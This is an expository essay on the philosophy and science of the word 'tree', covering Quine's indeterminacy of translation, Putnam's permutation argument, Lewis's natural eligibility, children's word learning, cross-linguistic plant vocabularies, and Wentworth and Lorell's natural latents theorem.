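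Davis can accept much of what Alexander says about Solomon, since an official who hears that whales belong to the sea ministry can correctly infer that he will need a boat. The two essays conflict over exceptions like the border that loops around a tomb. Alexander would allow such an exception in a category if people had a good enough reason, while Davis would object that it makes the category a worse guide to the things it covers.

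Most definitions of a tree leave out some features but do so consistently. Crowther and colleagues ignore the width of crowns, and Brandt and colleagues ignore the thickness of stems, but each team applies its rule to every plant it examines. A forest map that doesn't show that a patch has lost 90% of its tree cover misleads anyone who uses it to find out where trees are disappearing, even though nobody left the loss out on purpose.

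## Reference: how the word "tree" attaches to anything

The council and the conservation officer differ on which plants count as trees, but both are plainly talking about whole plants. Some philosophers have doubted that anything makes the word "tree" refer to whole plants. They argue that everything English speakers say and do with the word would fit just as well if the word referred to parts of trees, or even to boulders.

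This claim is much stronger than the claim that the word has vague boundaries. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls indeterminacy moderate when the rival interpretations of a word have much in common, and he thinks nobody should deny that this sort exists. The disagreement between the council and the officer about "tree" involves only moderate indeterminacy. Indeterminacy is radical when the rival interpretations can be as different as trees and boulders.

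### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. Suppose instead that they say it when they see a tree. The linguist points at various things, asks "Gavagai?", and finds that people agree exactly when a tree is in view, so she translates the word as "tree".

Quine objects that other translations fit the evidence equally well. "Gavagai" might apply to undetached parts of trees, or to brief stages of trees, such as an oak during a single minute. Whenever a tree is in view, some of its parts and one of its stages are too, so people would agree that the word applies on the same occasions. The word might even name a single scattered object made up of all the world's trees.

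More pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a tree also points at a part and a stage of it, so the linguist has to ask about identity and number. She might point at an oak's trunk, then at one of its branches, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If people say yes, "gavagai" doesn't seem to mean a part, since the trunk and the branch are different parts. But she also had to translate the word for "same", and if she translates it as "part of the same tree as", their answer is compatible with "gavagai" meaning a part.

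| "Gavagai" applies to | "This is the same gavagai as that" | "There are two gavagais" |
|---|---|---|
| trees | this tree is that tree | there are two trees |
| undetached tree parts | this part belongs to the same tree as that part | there are parts of two trees |
| brief tree stages | this stage belongs to the same tree as that stage | there are stages of two trees |

All three translations lead her to expect the same answers, so Quine concludes that there is no further fact about which one is right. In practice she will choose "tree". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his explanation, which is that translators assume a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. This assumption suits rabbits better than oaks, which stay put and have much of their structure underground. Quine regards it as a practical habit with no objective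 basis.

His argument counts only what people can observe of one another's behaviour, so someone who thinks the mind also helps to fix meaning can resist it. If speakers remember whole trees and never one-minute stages of trees, that seems a good reason to translate "gavagai" as "tree". Vann McGee, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, hesitates over this reply because, if using a word correctly requires the right mental state as well as the right behaviour, parents can't tell whether a child has learned it.

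Even if Quine is right, his argument does little to support the view that the category of trees is arbitrary. We can't say what an undetached tree part is without saying which plants are trees, so all three translations distinguish oaks from bushes in the same way.

### Putnam's permutation

Hilary Putnam's argument also threatens that line. Imagine a world that contains only an oak called Oscar, a pine called Penny and a boulder called Boris. The oak is taller than the pine, which is taller than the boulder. Now change what every word refers to by replacing the oak with the pine, the pine with the boulder, and the boulder with the oak.

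| Expression | Usual reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Oscar" | the oak | the pine |
| "Penny" | the pine | the boulder |
| "Boris" | the boulder | the oak |
| "tree" | the oak, the pine | the pine, the boulder |
| "is taller than" | oak to pine, oak to boulder, pine to boulder | pine to boulder, pine to oak, boulder to oak |

"Penny is a tree" was true because the pine is a tree. It is still true, because "Penny" now refers to the boulder and "tree" now applies to it. "Boris is a tree" is still false, because "Boris" now refers to the oak, which "tree" no longer covers. "Every tree is taller than Boris" is still true, because "taller than" now stands for a relation that the pine and the boulder each have to the oak.

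This works for any sentence. Write *T* for the things "tree" originally applied to, *x* for the thing a name originally referred to, and π for the replacement. Since π never sends two objects to the same place,

*x* is in *T* if and only if π(*x*) is in π(*T*).

The same holds for relations, and words such as "not", "and" and "every" build longer sentences out of these simple ones, so the shuffle changes no sentence's truth value. Three objects can be shuffled in six ways, including leaving them all in place, and two of the six assign "tree" to any given pair of objects. A complete list of the true sentences therefore gives no more reason to take "tree" to refer to the oak and the pine than to the pine and the boulder.

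We have to reassign the words together. If we reassigned only "tree", then "Oscar is a tree" would become false, because "Oscar" would still refer to the oak. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, doubt that Putnam's method could work on a single word. It matters less which objects we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* starts with three sprinters and the phrase "is Jamaican", then replaces the sprinters with the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and applies the phrase to odd numbers, which leaves the same sentences true.

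Putnam extended the argument to cover the objection someone might make that speakers know not only which sentences are true, but also what would make them true in other circumstances. Abbott and Hauser report his example, the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He reinterprets "cat" so that it applies to cherries in possible worlds where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, to cats in worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks in all other worlds. With a matching change to "mat", the sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as before.

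According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam meant the result to discredit metaphysical realism, which allows that even a theory that met every test we could devise might be false. He thought realists couldn't avoid the absurd conclusion that "cat" might refer to cherries, which he didn't believe himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he eventually rejected the argument, and in 2015 agreed that a theory that is ideal as far as we can tell might still be false.

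### Samples, experts and natural candidates

An obvious reply is that boulders don't cause people to say "tree". When the inhabitants of the three-object world named Penny, they were looking at the pine. If a word refers to whatever the right causal chain connects it to, the shuffled interpretation is wrong.

But causal contact does little to rule out Quine's alternatives, because nobody can see or touch a tree without seeing or touching part of it. It also leaves open which things besides the samples the word applies to. Someone who learns "tree" from an oak has been in contact with an oak, a woody plant and a living thing. For gold, a hidden essence shared by the samples could settle this, but trees don't seem to have one. *Putnam's paradox*, a 2025 handout for a metaphysics course, raises the more general worry about what guarantees that a causal chain is the right one.

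A speaker can also rely on other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the trees apart. He imagined a duplicate of himself on a planet just like Earth, except that people there swap the two words. The duplicate's thoughts would match his own, but the duplicate's word "elm" would refer to beeches. So what a speaker refers to depends on her community as well as on what is in her head.

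This explanation suits "elm" better than "tree". Experts on trees don't always agree. BGCI and the University of Sydney, for example, disagree about species that never grow taller than 4 m. Speakers might also refuse to defer to experts. Most people would go on calling palms trees even after an anatomist explained that palms have no wood. Relying on experts also doesn't explain what fixes the reference of the experts' own words.

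Lewis looks for the missing constraint in the things referred to. Adapting a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposes that some classes are more eligible than others to be what a word means, because their members are alike in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things, and all three are far more eligible than a random assortment. The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones in physics, such as mass and charge. The longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less eligible it is. The correct interpretation of a language best balances eligibility with making people's beliefs come out true.

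Interpreting "tree" requires both eligibility and fit with usage. Oaks are more alike than trees are, so eligibility alone would favour "oak" as the meaning. But people constantly call pines and palms trees, and that interpretation would make most of those statements false. The pairing of pine and boulder makes all the statements true, but it is a poor class. On Lewis's view, then, trees don't have to be as good a natural kind as gold, only a better class than the rivals that fit people's usage about as well. He expects moderate indeterminacy to remain because the balance between eligibility and usage is itself vague, and the 4 m plant could easily be one of the indeterminate cases.

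Lewis has a weaker reply to Quine, however. He concedes in a note that stages and undetached parts of rabbits seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. The same must be true of stages and undetached parts of trees.

### Is each reply just more theory?

Putnam thought he could answer any constraint of this kind. Suppose a realist says that "tree" refers to the things that cause people to use the word in a certain way. Putnam replies that this is just more theory, because the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as "tree". We can let "cause" relate the boulder to people's utterances wherever it used to relate the pine to them. The realist's sentence will then be true, while "tree" still applies to the boulder. He could treat "eligible" the same way, by letting it apply to the class containing the pine and the boulder.

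Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. A correct interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true. If reference requires causation, the word can't refer to the boulder, because the boulder didn't cause the utterances, whatever anyone means by "cause". Similarly, if a bridge can hold only ten tonnes, a driver can't get a heavier lorry across by reinterpreting the word "tonne" on the sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Bays making a parallel point about set theory, that a philosopher who says which structures she intends is describing those structures, not just giving Putnam more sentences to reinterpret.

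A challenger can still ask what the words in this answer refer to, and then ask the same about the next answer. Lewis admits that nobody can win a debate under those rules, but "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." This seems right, and it removes the main obstacle to saying that "tree" refers to trees. But it leaves open which constraint determines what the word refers to. Lewis is confident that some constraint does, because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, but he is less certain that it is eligibility.

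### Grue

The grue things are one of Lewis's examples of a poor class. Nelson Goodman introduced the word in the mid-twentieth century to raise a problem about prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence that all emeralds are green seems to support equally well the claim that they are all grue. But if they are all grue, any emerald that nobody examines before the date is blue.

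We can do the same with trees by calling something a "troulder" if it is a tree that someone examines before 2040, or a boulder that nobody examines before then. Every tree that foresters have measured so far is a troulder, so if they have found that trees get thicker with age, they have equally found that troulders do. They should then apparently expect the boulders still unexamined in 2040 to get thicker too. A linguist faces the same difficulty with meaning, because all her recordings of people calling an examined plant a tree also fit the hypothesis that "tree" means "troulder".

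Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" has to mention a date only because we start with "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that the word is artificial. If we define "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue", someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Dennett's test for real patterns had a similar problem, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

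Lewis would say that green things really are more alike than grue things are, whichever words people start with. Goodman appealed instead to history, since people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never relied on "grue" in this way. Lewis would therefore favour "tree" over "troulder" because trees really are more alike than troulders are, while Goodman would favour it because of speakers' habits.

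### How children learn a noun

Perfors (2014) points out in *Bayesian inference in word learning* that a child learning to speak is in much the same position as Quine's linguist. A child who hears "dog" could take it to mean undetached dog parts, or furry animals 93 million miles from the sun. She could also take "tree" to mean a branch, the colour green or a troulder. Yet children learn what such words mean from a few examples.

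Psychologists have found that young children tend to take a new noun as the name of a whole object rather than one of its parts. This bias helps explain how they learn a word like "tree", since it makes "undetached tree part" an unlikely guess. Animals without language also seem to perceive whole objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which newly hatched chicks imprinted on an object whose middle was hidden. On their second day of life, they could approach either a complete version of the object or one with a gap in the middle, and they chose the complete one. Human infants similarly perceive a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it.

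Children also have a shape bias. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that children who learned a name for an unfamiliar object tended to extend it to objects of the same shape, even when size or texture differed. This bias would help a child extend "tree" from one oak to another, and perhaps to a palm, which also has a trunk with leaves at the top. It would help less with a seedling, and it might lead her to call a large mushroom a tree.

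The child can't learn from either bias how general a word is. If her father points at an oak and says "tree", he could be naming oaks, trees or plants. In one traditional theory, she starts with a list of possible meanings and crosses off those that don't fit. In another, she gradually associates the word with features of the things she sees when she hears it. Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, proposed instead that learners weigh possible meanings by their probability, to explain how people can generalise from one or a few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested the idea in two experiments with three- and four-year-olds.

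The fullest account is in Xu and Tenenbaum (2007). Adults and preschool children heard a new word for one object or for three, and then chose which other objects it applied to. The three might all be Dalmatians, dogs of different breeds, or animals of different kinds. After a single Dalmatian, people often extended the word to other dogs. After three Dalmatians they mostly kept it to Dalmatians, and after three different dogs they applied it to dogs in general. Children were less willing than adults to extend a word from a single example, but they also narrowed it after three similar ones.

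Crossing off meanings can't explain the narrowing, because three Dalmatians fit "dog" and "animal" as well as one does. In the probabilistic account, the learner notices a coincidence. If the word meant "dog", three examples chosen at random probably wouldn't all be Dalmatians. If a meaning covers *n* things, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/*n*, so after *k* examples that fit the meaning

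probability of the meaning ∝ prior probability × (1/*n*)^*k*.

Suppose a child's neighbourhood has 200 plants, including 40 trees, of which 10 are oaks. Before she sees any examples, she gives "trees" a probability of 0.8 and "oaks" and "plants" 0.1 each.

| Examples of the word | Oaks | Trees | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| one oak | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| three oaks | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| an oak, a pine and a palm | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

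When a child hears a word applied to one oak, the best guess is that it means "trees", but after three oaks, "oaks" becomes much more likely. Hearing it applied to three different kinds of tree makes "trees" nearly certain, even though the child has never heard anyone say that something isn't a tree.

But the formula only compares the meanings on the list. If the list included "exactly these three oaks", each example would have a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/10, and the evidence would favour this meaning over "oaks" by a factor of 37. The child avoids this meaning only because she initially gave it a very low probability or never considered it. "Troulder" is even harder to exclude. If someone has already examined every boulder nearby, the troulders in the neighbourhood are just the 40 trees, so no examples from there could distinguish "troulder" from "tree".

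The learner, then, supplies the candidate meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum had to give their model a list of possible meanings, which they based on people's judgements of how similar the objects were. This supports Wentworth's claim that a child must have grouped trees together before she hears the word, but it doesn't explain why she groups them that way. Dogs really resemble one another in many respects, so people might judge them similar either because of what dogs are like or because of how human minds work. Experiments with ordinary dogs, vehicles and vegetables can't distinguish between these explanations.

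The speaker's intentions also help a child learn what a word refers to. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Using speakers' referential intentions* (a different Goodman), built a model that infers what a speaker intends to refer to while learning what the words mean, and tested it on recorded interactions between mothers and children. A father who says "tree" probably has the whole oak in mind, so a child inclined to notice whole objects will usually guess correctly. If both had been inclined to notice one-minute stages of the oak instead, they might have understood each other just as well.

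Evidence from other species could help show how much the world contributes. Chicks and human infants both see a partly hidden object as a whole, as we would expect if any learner in a world of solid objects came to do so. But chicks and humans are also distantly related, so the likeness might come from similar conditions or from something both inherited, as with island plants that became woody.

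## Agreement among languages and among people

Wentworth predicted that people who had lived among trees, but isolated from everyone else, would have a word for trees that matched ours fairly well. Nobody can run that experiment, but linguists and anthropologists have compared plant words across a great many languages, including many whose speakers had little or no contact with one another.

### Trees, wood and forests

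The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev used words for trees and forests to show that languages divide the same subject matter in different places. Withalm (2008) reproduces Umberto Eco's account of the French and German words. French speakers use *bois* both for wood as a material and for a small wood, and *forêt* for a larger, denser one. German speakers use *Holz* for the material and *Wald* for woods of either size. Danish speakers have only two words to cover trees, wood as a material, and woods of any size.

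| | A tree | Wood as a material | A small wood | A large forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | *træ* | *træ* | *skov* | *skov* |
| German | *Baum* | *Holz* | *Wald* | *Wald* |
| French | *arbre* | *bois* | *bois* | *forêt* |

The example supports the sceptic less than it might seem to. French *arbre* and German *Baum* cover much the same things, and although Danish *træ* also means wood, Danes don't confuse trees with timber. They count trees (*et træ*, *to træer*) but not the material, much as English speakers count chickens but not chicken meat. However, these languages are related and their speakers have been neighbours for centuries, so their agreement about trees isn't independent.

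Urban (2012), in *Analyzability and semantic associations in referring expressions*, made the same comparison for languages around the world. Speakers of Ngambay, in Chad, can use *kake* for a tree, its wood, a branch or a forest. Yaqui speakers in Mexico use *juya* for a tree or a forest and *kuta* for wood. Speakers of Imbabura Quechua, in Ecuador, have a different word for each of the four.

In 1981 Stanley Witkowski, Cecil Brown and Paul Chase reported that two thirds of the languages in their sample had a single word for "tree" and "wood", and Urban's figure was close to theirs. They thought that words for trees tend to come from words for wood. Words for "tree" that contain the word for "wood" plus something else would be evidence for this, but Urban found only one unambiguous case in his sample. In Manange, a language of Nepal, the word for a tree combines "wood" with an element meaning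 a trunk or copse. Urban's list of meanings didn't include wood, so he couldn't check how often words for "wood" are built from words for "tree".

Linguists say that a language colexifies two meanings if it has one word form for both. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes CLICS, a database of such cases that covers several thousand languages. In an earlier version of CLICS, *Concept TREE* lists 361 words for "tree" that also mean "wood", 67 that also mean "stick", 62 "fire", 21 "plant" and 17 "forest". The 361 words come from 59 language families, more than for any other pair of meanings in the database. So many families are unlikely to have inherited or borrowed the pattern from one source. The link with fire is probably more local, since it is common in eastern New Guinea and northern Australia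 but rare elsewhere.

However, a shared word form doesn't always indicate a shared concept. The same list has 11 words that mean both "tree" and "bird", and some of these are presumably coincidences. Such databases are also poor at finding languages that lack a word for trees, because their compilers start from a fixed list of meanings and look for the word closest to each. For example, CLICS gives Hawaiian *lāʔau* and Aymara *ali* as words for both "plant" and "tree". From these entries alone, we can't tell whether speakers of either language have one broad category or two categories with the same name.

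### The order in which plant words appear

Anthropologists who study how people name plants distinguish several levels of category. Brown gives oak, maple and walnut as examples of generic classes, and tree, vine and bush as examples of life-forms, the broader classes that contain generic classes.

In 1977 Brown surveyed life-form words, using dictionaries, ethnographers' reports and a few interviews. He defined trees as relatively large and chiefly woody plants, and concluded that languages acquire life-form words in a fairly regular order. If a language has only one, it will be "tree". The second covers small non-woody plants (Brown called them "grerbs", from "grass" and "herb"). Words for vines, bushes and grasses follow. He later inferred much the same sequence from a sample of 188 languages, except that the second word could mean "grass". Some of those languages had no life-form words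 for plants, and so no word for trees in his sense. Turner, Ignace and Compton (1992), who compared tree names among indigenous peoples of British Columbia, likewise call "tree" one of the first broad plant classes to receive a name.

If Brown is right, Wentworth's isolated group would probably have a word for trees, but might have dozens of names for particular kinds and no general word. A general word can also develop from the name of a particular kind. In Cocopa, a language of the lower Colorado River, the word for "tree" also means "willow", and the Cupeño of southern California also used their word for "cottonwood" to mean "tree".

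Brown's explanation supports Wentworth less than his results do. He thought people everywhere notice birds and snakes because each group has many distinctive features that go together, such as the feathers, wings and beaks of birds. He denied that this was true of trees. In his view, people name trees because size and shape are useful for classifying almost anything, and because people tend to divide things into opposites, such as tall and short or woody and non-woody. They name the extremes before what lies between, so they have a word for "tree" before they have one for "bush".

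The difference may be one of degree, since trees also have features that tend to go together. But a passerby can see many fewer such features in trees than in birds. If Brown is right about perception, a concept of trees could be nearly universal among people because of how they divide up sizes, and another kind of learner might not form it.

### What the words cover

In *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, the anthropologists Randall and Hunn (1984) objected that Brown had relied too much on rough translations. One of Brown's sources was an article in which Randall had translated *kayu* as "trees". The word is from Sinama, which the Samal of the southern Philippines speak. Randall had meant the translation only as a reminder of the approximate meaning. He later interviewed 17 Samal in detail about their plant categories.

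Everyone knew the word, and each person listed between 7 and 44 kinds of *kayu*. Most were large, hard plants that Americans would consider typical trees. But when the Samal explained what makes something *kayu*, they talked about firewood, houses and canoes. Only a schoolteacher mentioned size. To find out whether shape or usefulness mattered more, Randall and Hunn looked for plants that have one without the other.

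| Plant | Shaped like a tree? | Useful wood? | Do the Samal call it *kayu*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hardwood | yes | yes | yes |
| Coconut palm | yes | very little | only 2 of the 17 listed it |
| Banana | roughly | no | no, the idea is ludicrous |
| *Bangkaw* mangrove | no: crooked, with many stems, 1.8 to 4.5 m tall | yes, as firewood | yes, nearly everyone listed it |

People listing things name what comes to mind first, so they sometimes leave out things they would accept if asked. That doesn't explain omissions of the coconut palm, because everyone Randall interviewed lived on a coconut plantation. Jackfruit and sweet mango, which have little useful wood, appeared low on people's lists or not at all, and many who did include such plants added that they weren't really *kayu*.

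Randall and Hunn concluded that Sinama probably has no life-form word for trees in Brown's sense, though it does have one for vines. Brown's 1977 survey included only four languages with a single life-form word, three with "tree" and one with "vine". Adding Sinama would make the count three to two. This is a serious problem for a claim about which word comes first, but it doesn't affect the many languages in which "tree" is one of several such words.

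Sahaptin, a language of the Columbia River basin in the north-western United States, has a word for trees, *patat*, that comes from a verb meaning to stand upright. A minority of the speakers Hunn consulted also used it for poles and standing dead trees. Their use of it for poles comes close to confirming Steiner's suspicion that some culture would disagree with Wentworth about cases like the stripped log, since a pole is much like a stripped log stood on end.

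The evidence from Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, is more favourable to Brown. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven found that it has four broad classes of plants: trees, vines, grasses and other herbaceous plants. The class of trees, *te'*, contains 178 named kinds. According to Randall and Hunn, Tzeltal speakers leave important plants out of the other three classes. They class a wild bean as a vine, for instance, but not the similar beans that people cultivate. Only *te'* seems to have no such restriction, so even Brown's critics accept that Tzeltal has a category of trees that depends on what the plants are like.

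A missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept. Tzeltal has no ordinary word for plants in general, but Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) argued in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* that its speakers treat plants as a category. The Samal might similarly recognise that palms and hardwoods have the same general shape without having a word for that shape. Randall's interviews show what *kayu* means, but they can't rule out that possibility.

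Schooling can also make languages look more alike than they once were. Samal people who had been to school often translated *kayu* into English as "tree" and then asked whether a banana was one. A researcher who interviewed only them might have concluded that the two words meant the same thing.

### "Oak" or "tree"

People who know both "tree" and "maple" may not use them equally often. In 1976 Eleanor Rosch, Carolyn Mervis and three colleagues asked Americans to list the attributes of things at different levels of generality. People listed few attributes for "furniture", many more for "chair", and hardly any extra for "kitchen chair". Rosch and her colleagues called the middle level basic, and found that people also preferred it when naming pictures. They had expected "maple" to be basic, as "chair" was, but people listed few attributes for "maple" beyond those listed for "tree", so the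 basic level for these participants was "tree".

They had expected "maple" because Berlin and his colleagues had described generic names, those at the level of "oak" or "maple", as the ones people usually use for plants. Someone who gathers firewood needs to know which kinds burn well, and the word "tree" doesn't distinguish them. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, so he would have had little use for the more specific names.

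Wolff and Medin (2001) suggest that city dwellers' knowledge of trees may have declined, even though they still see trees every day, because their culture gives that knowledge less support. Brown similarly suggested that people in towns need fewer names for particular plants and so rely more on general ones. If so, the people who live closest to trees may have the least need for a word for trees in general, though Wentworth's prediction seems to depend on the opposite being true.

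The best level of description depends on what someone knows, as well as on what the plants have in common. An expert may say "oak" where a novice says "tree", but the expert can still agree that every oak is a tree, so this difference doesn't make the category arbitrary.

### Differences between speakers of one language

Speakers of the same language may also have different concepts behind the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many versions of a concept there are. They tested concepts of ten animals and ten American politicians, but no plants, so their results apply to trees only by analogy.

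In the first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States each received one target animal, such as a finch, and judged which of two other animals it was more similar to, such as a whale or a penguin. Each person saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most of them weren't guessing.

Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers. The model favours few groups unless the data justify more, and allows for inconsistency in individual answers. With about 90 people for each word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 for each politician.

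To estimate how many versions a larger sample would reveal, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species have turned up only once, the ecologist has probably missed others. Suppose the model finds *S* versions among *n* people, with *f*₁ of them held by one person each and *f*₂ by two people each. In its simplest form, the estimate is

total versions ≈ *S* + [(*n* − 1)/*n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

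For example, if 90 people had 8 versions, and 3 of those versions belonged to one person each and 1 belonged to two people, the estimate would be 8 + (89/90) × 9/2, or about 12. Marti and colleagues used a refined formula that can only raise this figure. Their estimates ranged from about 5 to 50, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty versions even for common nouns.

The number of versions matters less than how many people hold each one. If ten versions are equally common, two people chosen at random have a 10% chance of sharing one. If 80% of people hold the same version and the rest divide equally among the other nine, the chance is about 64%. Marti and colleagues estimated chances of 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

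People greatly overestimated this agreement. Each time they answered, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The average guess stayed near two thirds whether the real figure was close to zero or about 80%, and rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. Most people who gave an answer that almost nobody else chose thought they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and found a similar number of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that this disagreement might have been about what "graceful" means.

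I would expect similar disagreements about trees. —

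## Natural latents: when two minds' concepts can be translated

People may agree about trees only because they have similar brains, but Wentworth has proposed a reason that would also apply to other kinds of mind. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a physical model of a forest that follows every particle. The model would contain everything there is to know about the trees, since it could predict whatever happens to them. But nothing in it would mark which particles make up a tree, so finding the trees would take a separate rule. A mind could therefore predict a forest perfectly without having the concept of a tree.

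No real mind can follow every particle. Someone looking at an oak from across a field can ignore the positions of its molecules and the exact pattern of its bark, because the random motion of the air erases nearly all information about them before it reaches her. She is better off keeping the few facts that matter at a distance, such as the oak's height and position. Wentworth calls summaries of this kind natural abstractions, and he expects minds with limited capacity to use them because they greatly reduce the computation needed for prediction.

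This reasoning supports two concepts, the individual tree and the category "tree". An observer who keeps only the oak's height and position has a reason to treat it as one object rather than as billions of cells. She needs a different reason to put oaks and pines in one category, and Wentworth's is that "tree" also summarises whatever we can learn from one tree about other trees far away.

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided his hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. His mathematics at the time dealt only with the third claim. As evidence for the hypothesis, he again cited how few examples a child needs to learn a word, but children might share the expectations that make this possible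 only because they are human.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about a house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth accepted that different abstractions would then be natural in different directions. An oak is a little like this house, because a walker receives light from its leaves while a fungus on its roots receives sugar.

### The theorem

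In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own. They are responding to Quine's problem that two theories can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. They consider two minds, Alice and Bob, who each model the same observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model includes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred to explain the observations.

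A latent variable Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between two rolls. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about the second roll from the first, but someone who knows it can't. A latent variable is redundant if we can work out its value from either observation alone:

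Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant across patches. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

Suppose a plantation is either all oak or all pine, with equal probability. Alice and Bob look at two of its trees and record whether each has broad leaves or needles and whether it is tall or short for its species. The leaves always match, while the heights are independent. Alice's latent variable is the species. It mediates between the trees and is redundant, meaning that either tree alone reveals it, so it is a natural latent. Bob's latent is the species together with the height of the first tree. It also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the second tree doesn't reveal the first one's height. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not vice versa.

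The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, that they agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts, and that each one's latent variable mediates between the parts. If Alice's is also redundant, then Bob's must determine it. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly:

1. Alice's latent is redundant, so *f*₁(*X*₁) always equals *f*₂(*X*₂). Bob makes the same predictions about the observations, so this is also true in his model.
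2. Suppose that some value of Bob's latent leaves open whether Alice's is *a* or *b*, with probabilities *p* and *q* that are both above zero.
3. Given that value, *f*₁(*X*₁) is *a* with probability *p*, and *f*₂(*X*₂) is *b* with probability *q*.
4. Bob's latent mediates, so these two events are independent and happen together with probability *pq*, which is above zero.
5. But then *f*₁(*X*₁) sometimes differs from *f*₂(*X*₂), which contradicts step 1.

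If Bob's latent did not determine the plantation's species, he would sometimes have to expect broad leaves on one specimen and needles on the other. He never does, so his latent must determine the species.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent variable, since *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. To be sure of working out her latent from Bob's in either case, Alice must be able to work it out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. When both use natural latents, each can work out the other's latent from their own.

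The result holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Conditional entropy measures, in bits, the average uncertainty about one variable that remains once another is known. Measured this way, Alice's uncertainty about her latent, given Bob's latent, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a woman flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two answers agree unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

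### From gas to trees

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant, meaning that we can estimate it very accurately from a small portion of the gas. A cubic millimetre of air has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to fix the temperature to roughly one part in 200 million. Temperature also mediates between distant portions, meaning that once we know it, the exact state of one portion gives almost no information about another. This is because collisions between molecules quickly scramble the details. A physicist from another planet who could explain why distant portions resemble each other would therefore have some quantity from which we could calculate temperature.

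*Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. In an online discussion, one writer suggested that the typical genome of a tree species is similarly a natural latent between its members. We can estimate this genome from a moderate sample, and most members are roughly independent given the genome and some background knowledge. The writer added that people could infer that something carried this shared information long before anyone could read its sequence.

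Some facts about a species are harder to recover from one specimen than the temperature of a gas is from a portion of it. If heights vary as much as in the earlier example of two curves, one specimen gives only a rough idea of the species' median height.

| Fact about the species | From one specimen | From 400 specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf shape and wood anatomy | yes | yes |
| Typical genome | mostly | yes |
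| Median height | typically within a factor of 1.6 | typically within 2.5% |
| Flowers of both sexes, in holly | no, since each holly has only one sex | yes |

Wentworth and Lorell deal with a similar difficulty by grouping observations. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, so the bias is a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Likewise, the median height of oaks could be a natural latent between two large samples, though not between two individual oaks.

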